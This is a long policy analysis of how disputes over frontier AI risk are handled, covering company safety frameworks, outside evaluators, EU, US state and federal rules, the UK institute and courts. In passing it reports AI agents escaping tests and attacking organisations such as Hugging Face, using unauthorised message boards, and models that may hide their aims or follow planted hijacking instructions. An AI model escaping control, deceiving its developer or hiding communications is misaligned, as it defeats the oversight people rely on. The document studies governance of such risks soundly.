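At Google DeepMind, an internal Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to Google (2026). A separate council on artificial general intelligence brings together senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Under an earlier version of the company's Frontier Safety Framework (Google DeepMind, 2025), a model could go on general release only after the "appropriate corporate governance body" had approved a safety case, an argument that safeguards have reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. The framework did not specify which body that was. The company added a governance section in April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis of that update, calls the section "thin" and finds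 that the framework still relies on internal judgement.

### When a company must ask outsiders

All three companies qualify what they promise about outside testing. Anthropic promises it "as appropriate" and OpenAI "when available and feasible". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* refers to involving external parties "where required or appropriate", but only to help guide the company's approach, which does not have to include testing a model.

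Because the company judges what is appropriate, it can leave evaluators out without breaking its own policy. OpenAI influences both of its conditions, availability and feasibility, though they sound more objective. An evaluator told of a release ten days beforehand may have no staff available, and a month of testing is not feasible if the company has set a release date less than a month away. Google's "required" adds an obligation only if another rule, such as a law, creates one.

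Anthropic's one firm rule is that it must obtain a full outside review of a risk report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and omits so much that readers could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can each declare that a report omits that much. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research.

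The rules for this review are stricter than those for an ordinary commissioned evaluation. The trust must approve the reviewers. They may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and nobody working on the review may be related to, live with or be in a romantic relationship with anyone there. Reviewers can publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. But the review need not delay a release. Reviewers receive the report after the executives have approved it, within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and then have 30 days to comment. Anthropic is trying to move the review earlier and may eventually require that.

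### Stronger safeguards without an answer

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections, which are stricter security measures and filters against help with weapons. Unlike with earlier models, Anthropic could not clearly rule out that Opus 4 crossed the threshold for biological risk, though it had not established that it did. Two months later OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT Agent as having "High" capability and turned on the matching safeguards, though it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

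Anthropic's rules put the burden of proof on anyone claiming a model was safe, so doubt was enough to require more protection. Since October 2024, the rules had required an affirmative case that a model was far enough below a threshold, instead of a set list of tests for the model to fail. Staff who thought Opus 4 was dangerous and staff who thought it was probably harmless could therefore agree that nobody had made that case. Anthropic released the model with more protection instead of delaying it.

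The decisions settled which safeguards the two companies would use, but not how much the models would have helped a novice, and the companies' experts could still disagree about that. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company's modelling suggested someone might be able to make something like COVID with the model's help, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. The laboratory trial published the following February found no clear benefit to novices on its main outcome, but it came too late to inform either decision and tested a different question from the one in the thresholds.

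Deciding to apply safeguards also doesn't guarantee that they work. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months it had overlooked a gap in its classifiers for dangerous content. As a result, it revised its past assessment of chemical and biological risk, a change noted on ai.rud.is. People who argued in 2025 about whether Opus 4 needed the protection had mostly assumed that Anthropic would apply it successfully.

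Anthropic handled doubt about automated research in a similar way in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to explain the risks of a misaligned model and how it had reduced them. Anthropic published a sabotage risk report on the model anyway.

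This approach is easiest when the precaution is ready and has fairly minor drawbacks. Anthropic already had its ASL-3 protections, so caution required some engineering and caused some unnecessary refusals. If a company cannot yet build the safeguards a higher threshold requires, the only precaution left may be to stop, which gives its executives a much stronger reason to decide that the evidence falls short.

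### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

On November 10, 2026, in an amended filing for its sale of shares, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had released Claude Mythos 5.2 and stated in the system card that the model did not trigger the threshold.

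Under the July policy, Anthropic reaches the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress undergoes a "dramatic acceleration" that probably comes from automating research. To meet the second condition, Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress" in AI's overall capabilities. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

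Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which together make training nine times as effective. A year at double the rate would make it about 81 times as effective (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate.

Anthropic has to compare the current rate of progress both with the rate it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest rate it has seen without such help, over at least three generations of models. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI, but AI kept it at the old rate. AI would have doubled the pace of research, but Anthropic would not have reached the threshold, because progress would be no faster than before. The company made this explicit in the July revision.

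#### Had Anthropic already crossed it?

METR thought it "plausible" that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote in a post quoted on Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, that the threshold "has already been crossed", as far as she could tell from her colleagues' November study and Anthropic's policy.

The policy's wording gives her reading good support. METR had estimated roughly a doubling, probably due mostly to AI, and had found no bottleneck that would stop it. The policy requires only that AI's role be plausible, which is easier to establish than METR's estimate of AI's share.

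Anthropic could reply that an estimate of about two, with a range that starts at 1.3, is not an observed doubling. METR also compared recent progress with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained rate. If progress was much faster during one stretch of that period, Anthropic could accept METR's figures and still conclude that recent progress fell short of the threshold.

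Because Anthropic used the word "expect", it did not need to settle this. It could act before a doubling showed up in test scores, without having to concede that it had missed one in the summer. But outsiders have less to check. They can dispute a measurement of current models if they see the data, but a forecast about unreleased models depends on plans and results that Anthropic keeps private.

The date still matters for the August report. If any model in that report had already crossed the threshold, and the redactions were extensive enough, Anthropic would have had to submit the whole report to outside review under its strict rules. Anthropic invited METR and SecureBio to review parts of the report, but it kept the right to veto the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues. A compulsory review would have given the reviewers more freedom to publish.

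#### What followed

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to pause. At this level, the company plans to pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical AI development, assess its models' alignment systematically, improve its attacks on its own safeguards, and publish risk reports with outside review. Its recommendations for the whole industry are more demanding, and it does not commit to meeting them unilaterally. They call for developers to make a strong argument that even users backed by the most capable states could not use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe.

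Anthropic promises to delay development in only two situations. In the first, it has or is about to have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the risk is contained, and its own protections are worse. It therefore doesn't promise to delay when it is in a close race with less careful companies. The reasoning is that if a careful company stopped, the others would set the pace. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund contrast this with the earlier policy, which included a commitment to pause.

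In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the October filing that the company would bring in embedded evaluators on its own but would slow down only if its competitors did too. The share sale went ahead nine days after the announcement about the threshold.

The announcement may not make the next outside review compulsory. The requirement depends on whether the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic based its announcement on future models. Anthropic could argue that no current model is highly capable, although a reader could answer that the threshold concerns the pace of progress and that Anthropic has said it was met. The next risk report is due by mid-February 2027, and Anthropic can avoid this dispute by commissioning a full review even if one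 isn't required.

### The trust's power to ask for a review

The Long-Term Benefit Trust can require an outside review of all or part of any risk report, whether or not a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic gave it this power on April 29, 2026, along with the right to approve reviewers and receive regular briefings. The trust could have used this power to test the August report's claim that the risk from automated research was low. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so as of mid-August, and thought it should at least require a review of the next report.

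The reviews that METR published in October and November do not show that the trust changed its mind. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote in the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that the company had started the process behind the November study earlier in the year. The October reviewers disclosed when Anthropic had engaged them, but the timing does not show that the trust asked for their work. The trust may also request a private review, so outsiders might not learn of one.

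The trust has more power over who runs the company than over any particular decision. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that after the share sale the trust would elect a majority of the board, while Amodei and his six co-founders would together hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Replacing directors is a slow way to object to a release that may be days away. A request for a review is quicker, and harder for executives to ignore if the result is public.

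### Who interprets the policy?

A company can avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. In 2023 Anthropic committed to define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached the third. When Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3, Obsolete reported that the company had not published the detailed warning signs it had promised for ASL-4. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the current one contained thresholds for ASL-4. The policy's changelog dates the decision to drop the commitment to March 31, 2025, less than two months before the release. Anthropic therefore followed the policy in force, but anyone who had relied on the original promise still had reason to complain.

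The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was about how to interpret the existing wording of the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI released this programming model in February 2026 and treated it as "High" in cybersecurity, the first model it had treated this way. As with biology, it said it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, complained that the framework also called for safeguards against misaligned behaviour in a model with this rating, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. California law requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so the complaint accused OpenAI of breaking the law as well as its own commitments.

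According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards applied only if a model combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said indirect tests and the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, but acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous.

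If OpenAI's reading is right, the dispute depends on whether the model had long-range autonomy, for which OpenAI had no definitive test. OpenAI had added safeguards because it was uncertain about the model's hacking ability, yet it accepted indirect evidence that the model was not autonomous enough to need further safeguards. It may have had much better evidence on autonomy, but the difference shows how a company can be cautious about one part of a rule and not another. If the Midas Project's reading is right, the further safeguards were due as soon as OpenAI applied the High rating, regardless of the model's autonomy.

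OpenAI could have clarified the passage before the release, when nobody would have suspected it of picking the reading that suited a finished product. It now also has to keep two documents consistent. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is its official framework under the California law and overlaps with the Preparedness Framework, so a future complaint may depend on which of the two contains the promise.

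### Staff who disagree

Employees are often the only people besides the decision-makers who can see the full evidence. Anthropic gives the complete risk report to at least 200 employees and a version with few redactions to all staff with regular clearance. Until July, it committed to giving all staff with regular clearance the complete report. Anthropic attributed the change to the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth, but it also means fewer people can notice if an important passage is missing from the public version.

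An employee who thinks Anthropic has broken the policy can report it anonymously. The company promises to investigate, to protect the employee from retaliation, and to give the board a quarterly summary of reports. If it confirms a violation that involves a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly. It "may" also tell the public, but does not have to. In March 2026 the company announced more ways to report a problem and a way to ask informal questions.

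These procedures handle broken rules better than differences of judgement. An employee who believes a risk is moderate when the report calls it low has not found a violation. Anthropic's executives must receive internal criticism of a report before they approve it, but they do not have to answer that criticism publicly. Outsiders learned that senior staff had disagreed about the August rating on misalignment only because Anthropic published its own model's review.

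Fear of the consequences can keep staff from raising concerns even when a procedure exists. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported for Vox that departing OpenAI employees risked losing equity they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's equity, and it released most former employees from the agreements. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to let staff raise concerns publicly if no adequate confidential process existed. OpenAI responded that it already had an anonymous hotline and agreed that the technology needed rigorous debate.

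Anthropic had used similar clauses in some severance agreements. McCandlish acknowledged this in July 2024 and said the company was removing them. Under its current policy, no such clause can stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly. Staff must still keep trade secrets, so an employee who disagrees with a risk rating can say so publicly but may be unable to publish the evidence.

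## What can governments, legislatures and courts settle?

A public authority can end a dispute about AI risk without persuading either side by ordering a developer to hand over evidence, change its conduct or pay a penalty. The European Commission has the broadest powers of this kind. As of December 6, 2026, it had used them only to request information, and no court appeared to have ruled on whether a frontier model poses a catastrophic risk.

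| Authority | Evidence it can demand | Whose tests it relies on | What it can decide | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Documents; access to models, up to an employee's level | The developer's, then its own or its appointed experts' | Fines, required safeguards, removal from the market | Requests for information |
| California | Safety frameworks, incident reports, summaries of risk assessments | The developer's | The attorney general can seek penalties in court | In force since January 2026; no penalty announced |
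| New York | Much the same as California | The developer's | Much the same as California | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois | The same, plus a redacted audit report every year | The developer's, with a hired auditor checking compliance | The attorney general can seek penalties in court | Audits begin in 2028 |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | None | Its own | Nothing binding | Tests by agreement; public report on DeepSeek |
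| UK AI Security Institute | None | Its own | Nothing binding | Tests by agreement; study of its own incident |
| Courts | Relevant documents and sworn testimony | Those of the two sides' experts | Liability, damages, orders to act or stop | Suits against OpenAI pending |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is in this category. Article 55 requires these developers to test their models, assess and reduce the risks, keep the models secure, and report serious incidents. The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until August 2, 2026.

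Developers can show that they comply by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). Its signatories recognise that they will often need methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. A reassuring result from a weak test is therefore not enough. The Code puts the burden of proof on the developer, as Anthropic's own rules did when the company released Claude Opus 4.

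#### When the Code requires outside evaluators

Appendix 3.5 of the Code commits signatories to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models for systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the two exceptions. A developer can skip this evaluation if it has already shown that the model is comparably safe to another one, or if it could not find an evaluator after reasonable efforts.

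The developer makes the first comparison itself, so it may use its own tests to justify skipping external ones. The AI Office can challenge that judgement, but probably only after the release. The second exception is harder to abuse. The Code's example of a reasonable effort is a public call for evaluators open for 20 business days, and a developer that finds nobody must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A company that gives evaluators ten days' notice would struggle to argue that it had searched properly.

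These commitments bind only developers that sign the Code. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, but Meta has not. NPR reports that the AI Act itself recommends outside evaluation but does not require it. Meta can therefore meet its legal duties in another way, although the Commission has warned non-signatories to expect more requests for information.

#### What the Commission can demand

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three increasingly severe powers. The Commission can demand documents. If these are insufficient, or if its scientific panel issues an alert, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can then require the developer to add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it. A developer that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

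The European Commission can demand far more access than most invited evaluators have received. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on July 20, lists source code, model weights (the numbers that training produces), the computers that host the model, and every level of access that the developer gives its employees. The developer may not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, which would stop the developer from collecting their questions and training a model to pass.

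The regulation also covers the evaluators' independence. When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, and any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. It does not have to reject an expert with such ties. A strict ban on such ties could exclude many of the people who have tested unreleased models, since even a non-profit that takes no fee usually signs an access agreement. The developer can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

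Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply with supporting evidence. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the unredacted documents in the file, provided they keep them confidential. This tests the evidence more thoroughly than a published review, because someone with a strong reason to find mistakes can see nearly all of it. The public may still see only a redacted decision.

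If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health or safety, the Commission can keep a model off the market on only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence of a breach looks sufficient at first sight. It could therefore block a release while experts still disagreed.

The AI Office's ability to use these powers depends partly on staff. About 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Christoph cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Until it grows, the office will probably rely on developers' documents in most cases and do its own evaluations in only a few.

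#### The scientific panel

The AI Act also gives a panel of outside scientists a formal way to warn of AI risks. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* lists 60 members, mostly academics but also professional model evaluators such as Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research. Members may not work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.

If a majority of members (31 on a panel of 60) agree that a model poses a concrete risk, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the office then has two weeks to decide whether to demand information, evaluate the model or require safeguards. It can also close the alert without doing any of these. If it asks the panel for more details, the two weeks start when it receives them.

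The panel cannot demand evidence from a developer directly. A member must get the support of a third of the panel and then ask the AI Office, which can refuse if it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate. Scientists on the panel who suspect a danger may therefore need the office's help to get the evidence that would justify an alert. The panel held a special meeting on October 9, 2026, about models escaping control, but the Commission's account of the panel's work, updated on November 5, mentions no alert.

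#### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first used its new powers to send information requests to more than 30 AI companies, Borak (2026) reported on August 26 in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. OpenAI and Anthropic received particular attention because their agents had broken out of tests and attacked other organisations. Both had voluntarily supplied documents about the incidents. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

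The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European organisations, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. It received the replies on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month but might wait until January. Two days later, a spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

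The first legal question is whether the AI Act covers the incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Some lawyers argue that the Commission therefore has no authority over the tests. If they are right, the exclusion affects more than the fine. The power to demand access to a model uses the same definition, so the Commission might also be unable to examine the internal research model that OpenAI held mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

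The opposing argument starts from Article 55, which requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. Much of a model's development happens before release, so exempting everything before release would leave the word "development" with little effect. A company could answer that the word refers to further work on models already on sale. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That would shift attention from the escaped model to the company's procedures.

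The exemption is a weaker defence for a model that was already on the market when it escaped. The Act also does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but legislators were probably thinking of planned real-world trials, and both companies had meant to keep their tests away from real targets.

If the Commission imposed a fine, the companies could ask the EU's courts to decide who was right about the exemption. If the courts upheld the fine, their ruling would establish that a company had assessed its models' risks inadequately, but not how likely those models were to cause a catastrophe.

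### Three US state laws

California passed its frontier AI law, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act followed in December, with amendments in March 2026, and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three as sharing a core template. They apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and reserve their main duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

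These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must also report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, or sooner if lives are in immediate danger. None of the three laws defines an acceptable level of risk or requires developers to get the state's permission before releasing a model.

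Prosecutors can therefore enforce the laws without proving that a model is dangerous. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, depends on what OpenAI's framework promised and whether the company did it. A judge could answer those questions without deciding what the model could do to a power grid. The drawback is that a vague framework contains fewer commitments that prosecutors can enforce.

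#### Illinois's audit

California relies mostly on what developers report about themselves. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes New York's amended law the same way, although WTOP reports that New York required a single audit when a developer first became large enough. Illinois is the first state to require an audit every year. The requirement begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

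Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, but the payment cannot depend on the findings. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models, and it must disclose conflicts of interest among the staff who did the work.

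The act does not define "financial interest". The term clearly covers an auditor that owns shares in the developer, but it may not cover one that earns millions by helping other companies install the developer's products, as Accenture does with Anthropic's. The act also leaves auditors with an incentive to please the developer so that it hires them again next year. Auditors in Gujarat had the same incentive when the factories chose and paid them, and they reported far less pollution than there was.

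The auditor will see more than the state will. The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the documents it has published under the act, but it can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

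These officials may ask for access to the report, but the developer can redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The National Law Review says the state receives full reports, which does not match the text of the act. However, the act exempts any unredacted copy that officials hold from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently thought officials might obtain one, perhaps during an investigation.

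TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, objected to the audits while the bill was in committee. Its representative, Ninia Linero, said Illinois would make private actors reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, certifications or clear rules, according to WTOP. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

TechNet's objection is stronger against an audit of a model's safety than against the audit Illinois adopted, which checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the act. An auditor can check fairly objectively whether a company ran the tests it promised. But a framework may promise a "strong argument" that a risk is low, and someone has to judge whether the argument is strong. The audit also covers the whole section of the act that requires it, including a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who checks compliance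 with that ban thoroughly will have to compare the company's public claims with its private evidence.

Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, thinks the audit covers too little. In a Capitol News Illinois story that WTOP republished, he pointed out that a company could follow its framework exactly and still release something risky. Auditing the risk itself would address his objection, but it would also give auditors more of the discretion that worries TechNet.

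#### False statements about risk

The act's ban on false statements may eventually bring disputes about frontier risk before a judge. It bars any frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It also bars large developers from misleading people about whether they are following their frameworks. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. According to the National Law Review, the ban takes effect on January 1, 2027, a year before the first audits.

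Suppose a developer says that a model's catastrophic risk is very low, while an internal report calls the evidence inconclusive. The attorney general might win by showing that the statement misled people about how much the developer knew, and would not have to prove that the risk was high. The developer would have to defend the statement with the evidence it had at the time, so an outside evaluator's private warning could matter to either side. A developer that commissioned a demanding review and reported the doubts accurately would have a better claim to good faith.

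This law could also make developers say less, since they can avoid giving the attorney general something to challenge by publishing generalities instead of detailed risk estimates. The required summaries limit how much a large developer can leave out, but it still has considerable freedom over the wording.

Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The threshold for reporting incidents is also high. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage, so a developer would have had to report a similar attack only if its model had deceived the company to get around the company's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.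 The developer makes that judgement first, which could keep a disputed incident out of the state's records.

The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer with $10 billion in annual turnover, the EU's 3% ceiling would be $300 million. Only the attorney general can sue under the Illinois act, so people who believe a developer has misled them about catastrophic risk would have to sue under another law.

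### The US federal government

No federal law requires outside evaluation of frontier models. On September 29, 2026, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia met President Trump and signed a voluntary pledge. Their companies promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. NPR reported that the document was a sign there would be no government regulation for now.

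A company could meet the pledge's wording with a short review by an evaluator of its choice, so the pledge does little for evaluators who want more time or access. But even voluntary public promises can have legal effects. US consumer protection law prohibits deceptive claims, and regulators have used it against companies that broke their own privacy policies. An attorney general might make the same argument against an AI company that advertised independent evaluation and then prevented it.

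The FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House introduced on July 23, would require audits and set a uniform national standard. Illinois has prepared for federal rules by allowing developers to comply with one instead of the state's incident-reporting and audit requirements, if state officials designate it as at least substantially equivalent.

#### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The federal government's main AI testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and took its current name in June 2025. CAISI writes guidance and tests models for risks such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. It cannot compel a developer to provide a model or stop a release. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give it access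 to major models before and after release.

CAISI can test openly downloadable models without the developer's permission. On September 30, 2025, it published an evaluation of three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, alongside four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. When testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker to hijack them. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's models lagged behind the American ones in performance, security and cost.

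Eric Hartford, who develops openly available models, called the report political and objected that it contained no evidence of hidden code or stolen data. His criticism applies to the national security warning drawn from the 94% figure and does not refute the figure itself. A model that is easy to talk into answering harmful requests is a problem for a company that wants to offer it to the public, but it is not evidence that the Chinese government can spy on its users.

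Critics also questioned the comparison, because a company that sells access to a model can surround it with filters, while someone who downloads a model has to add their own. CAISI made the overall comparison fairer by including gpt-oss, which is also free to download. Its test of political content is harder to defend as neutral, because it included only misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party and so could not detect any other government's influence. DeepSeek's models repeated those claims four times as often as the American ones.

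CAISI chose this subject partly because the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had told the Commerce Department to examine Chinese models for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. When CAISI published its results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed the danger of relying on foreign AI. His department also promotes American exports, so it stood to gain from a poor result for DeepSeek.

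A government test can therefore be independent of every developer and still serve the government's interests. CAISI's measurements may still be accurate, and other researchers can download the same DeepSeek models and try to repeat them, which outsiders cannot do with most developers' tests of unreleased models. Someone deciding whether to use DeepSeek could accept the security results and give the political conclusions much less weight. An equally detailed public report that embarrassed a leading American developer would be more convincing evidence of CAISI's neutrality.

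### The United Kingdom

The UK AI Security Institute can test models for dangerous biological, chemical and hacking abilities, measure how well safeguards resist attack, and study whether models misbehave. It can also consult the intelligence services. When it began, it said it was a supplement to developers' testing, not a regulator, and would not certify any system as safe.

No law requires a developer to give the institute an unreleased model, a version without safeguards or internal documents. The institute can publish its concerns, advise ministers or decline to endorse a company's claim, but it cannot order the company to delay a release. In August 2025, TIME reported that Google had given the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it to the public. Sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking the promise it had made at the Seoul summit, but the institute could not penalise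 the company.

When access is voluntary, a developer may show more to scientists who cannot fine it, and its engineers may speak more freely. But the institute then has to preserve its relationship with the developer, as METR does, even though taxpayers fund the institute. It has published findings that companies would have preferred to avoid, including its study of Claude Mythos 5, but it already held the records of the incident in that study. It would have been in a much weaker position if the incident had happened inside Anthropic and the company had refused to cooperate.

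### The courts

A court can compel more evidence than an invited evaluator can request, but only about a dispute someone brings to it. In October 2026, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following Florida's suit in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. California's November suit, which cites the attack on Hugging Face, is more closely related to frontier risk.

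#### Disclosure

Before a trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath. California could ask OpenAI for logs, messages between engineers, drafts of its incident report, and the passages it removed from METR's report. OpenAI could object that a request is excessive or would expose trade secrets. A judge can then narrow the request or let only outside lawyers and experts see the material, so a claim of secrecy does not usually prevent all disclosure, as it can in a commissioned evaluation.

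In January 2026, a federal judge upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, in copyright suits by news organisations and authors. OpenAI had argued that this would invade its users' privacy. The order shows how much data a court can demand from an AI developer, although the suits had nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

Disclosure also gives developers a reason to be careful about what they write down. An internal memo that calls a model dangerous could become the main evidence against the company. Some developers might respond by fixing the problem, and others by asking staff to discuss it only with lawyers, whose advice is usually exempt from disclosure.

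#### Cross-examination

At a trial, lawyers can question a witness about every choice behind a conclusion. OpenAI's lawyers could ask a METR investigator how many transcripts a human had read in full, and whether an AI model that took part in the attack had also summarised the attack. California's lawyers could ask OpenAI's engineers why they had not noticed earlier that agents were using unauthorised message boards. A witness cannot refuse to discuss a subject on the grounds that a contract put it outside the scope of a review.

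Questioning of this kind is good at exposing undisclosed conflicts of interest, missing records and overconfidence, but it is less suited to finding out why a model behaved as it did. An expert who explains things badly may still be right, and jurors may remember a confident answer better than the statistical uncertainty in a result. If the judge ordered OpenAI to provide the model, both sides' experts could rerun it to look for the cause of an incident.

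#### Which evidence a judge will allow

US judges can exclude expert evidence before a jury hears it. In federal courts, the side offering an expert must show that the opinion probably rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied. Since the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, judges have considered whether anyone has tested the method, whether other specialists have reviewed and accepted it, and how often it is wrong. State courts have their own rules. California judges, for example, can exclude speculative expert opinions.

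An evaluator who ran a hacking test 100 times, recorded the settings and reported the uncertainty could explain the method to a court fairly easily. An expert who relied on an alignment test would have more difficulty, because nobody knows how often such tests miss a model that is hiding its aims. An opinion that a risk is "very low but not negligible" might be reasonable, but a judge could ask what method produced it and whether another expert using the same method would agree.

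Hearsay rules, which restrict the use of statements made outside court, would also affect commissioned evaluations. Under the federal rules, California could use OpenAI's system cards and incident report against the company, because they are its own statements. OpenAI generally could not submit the same documents to prove that its models were safe, and would need witnesses who could defend the claims. An outside evaluator's favourable report would face a similar restriction, so its author might have to testify. The rules make an exception for findings from a legally authorised government investigation, unless the circumstances suggest that the findings are untrustworthy. In a case about DeepSeek, lawyers might use that condition to challenge CAISI's neutrality.

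#### What a verdict would establish

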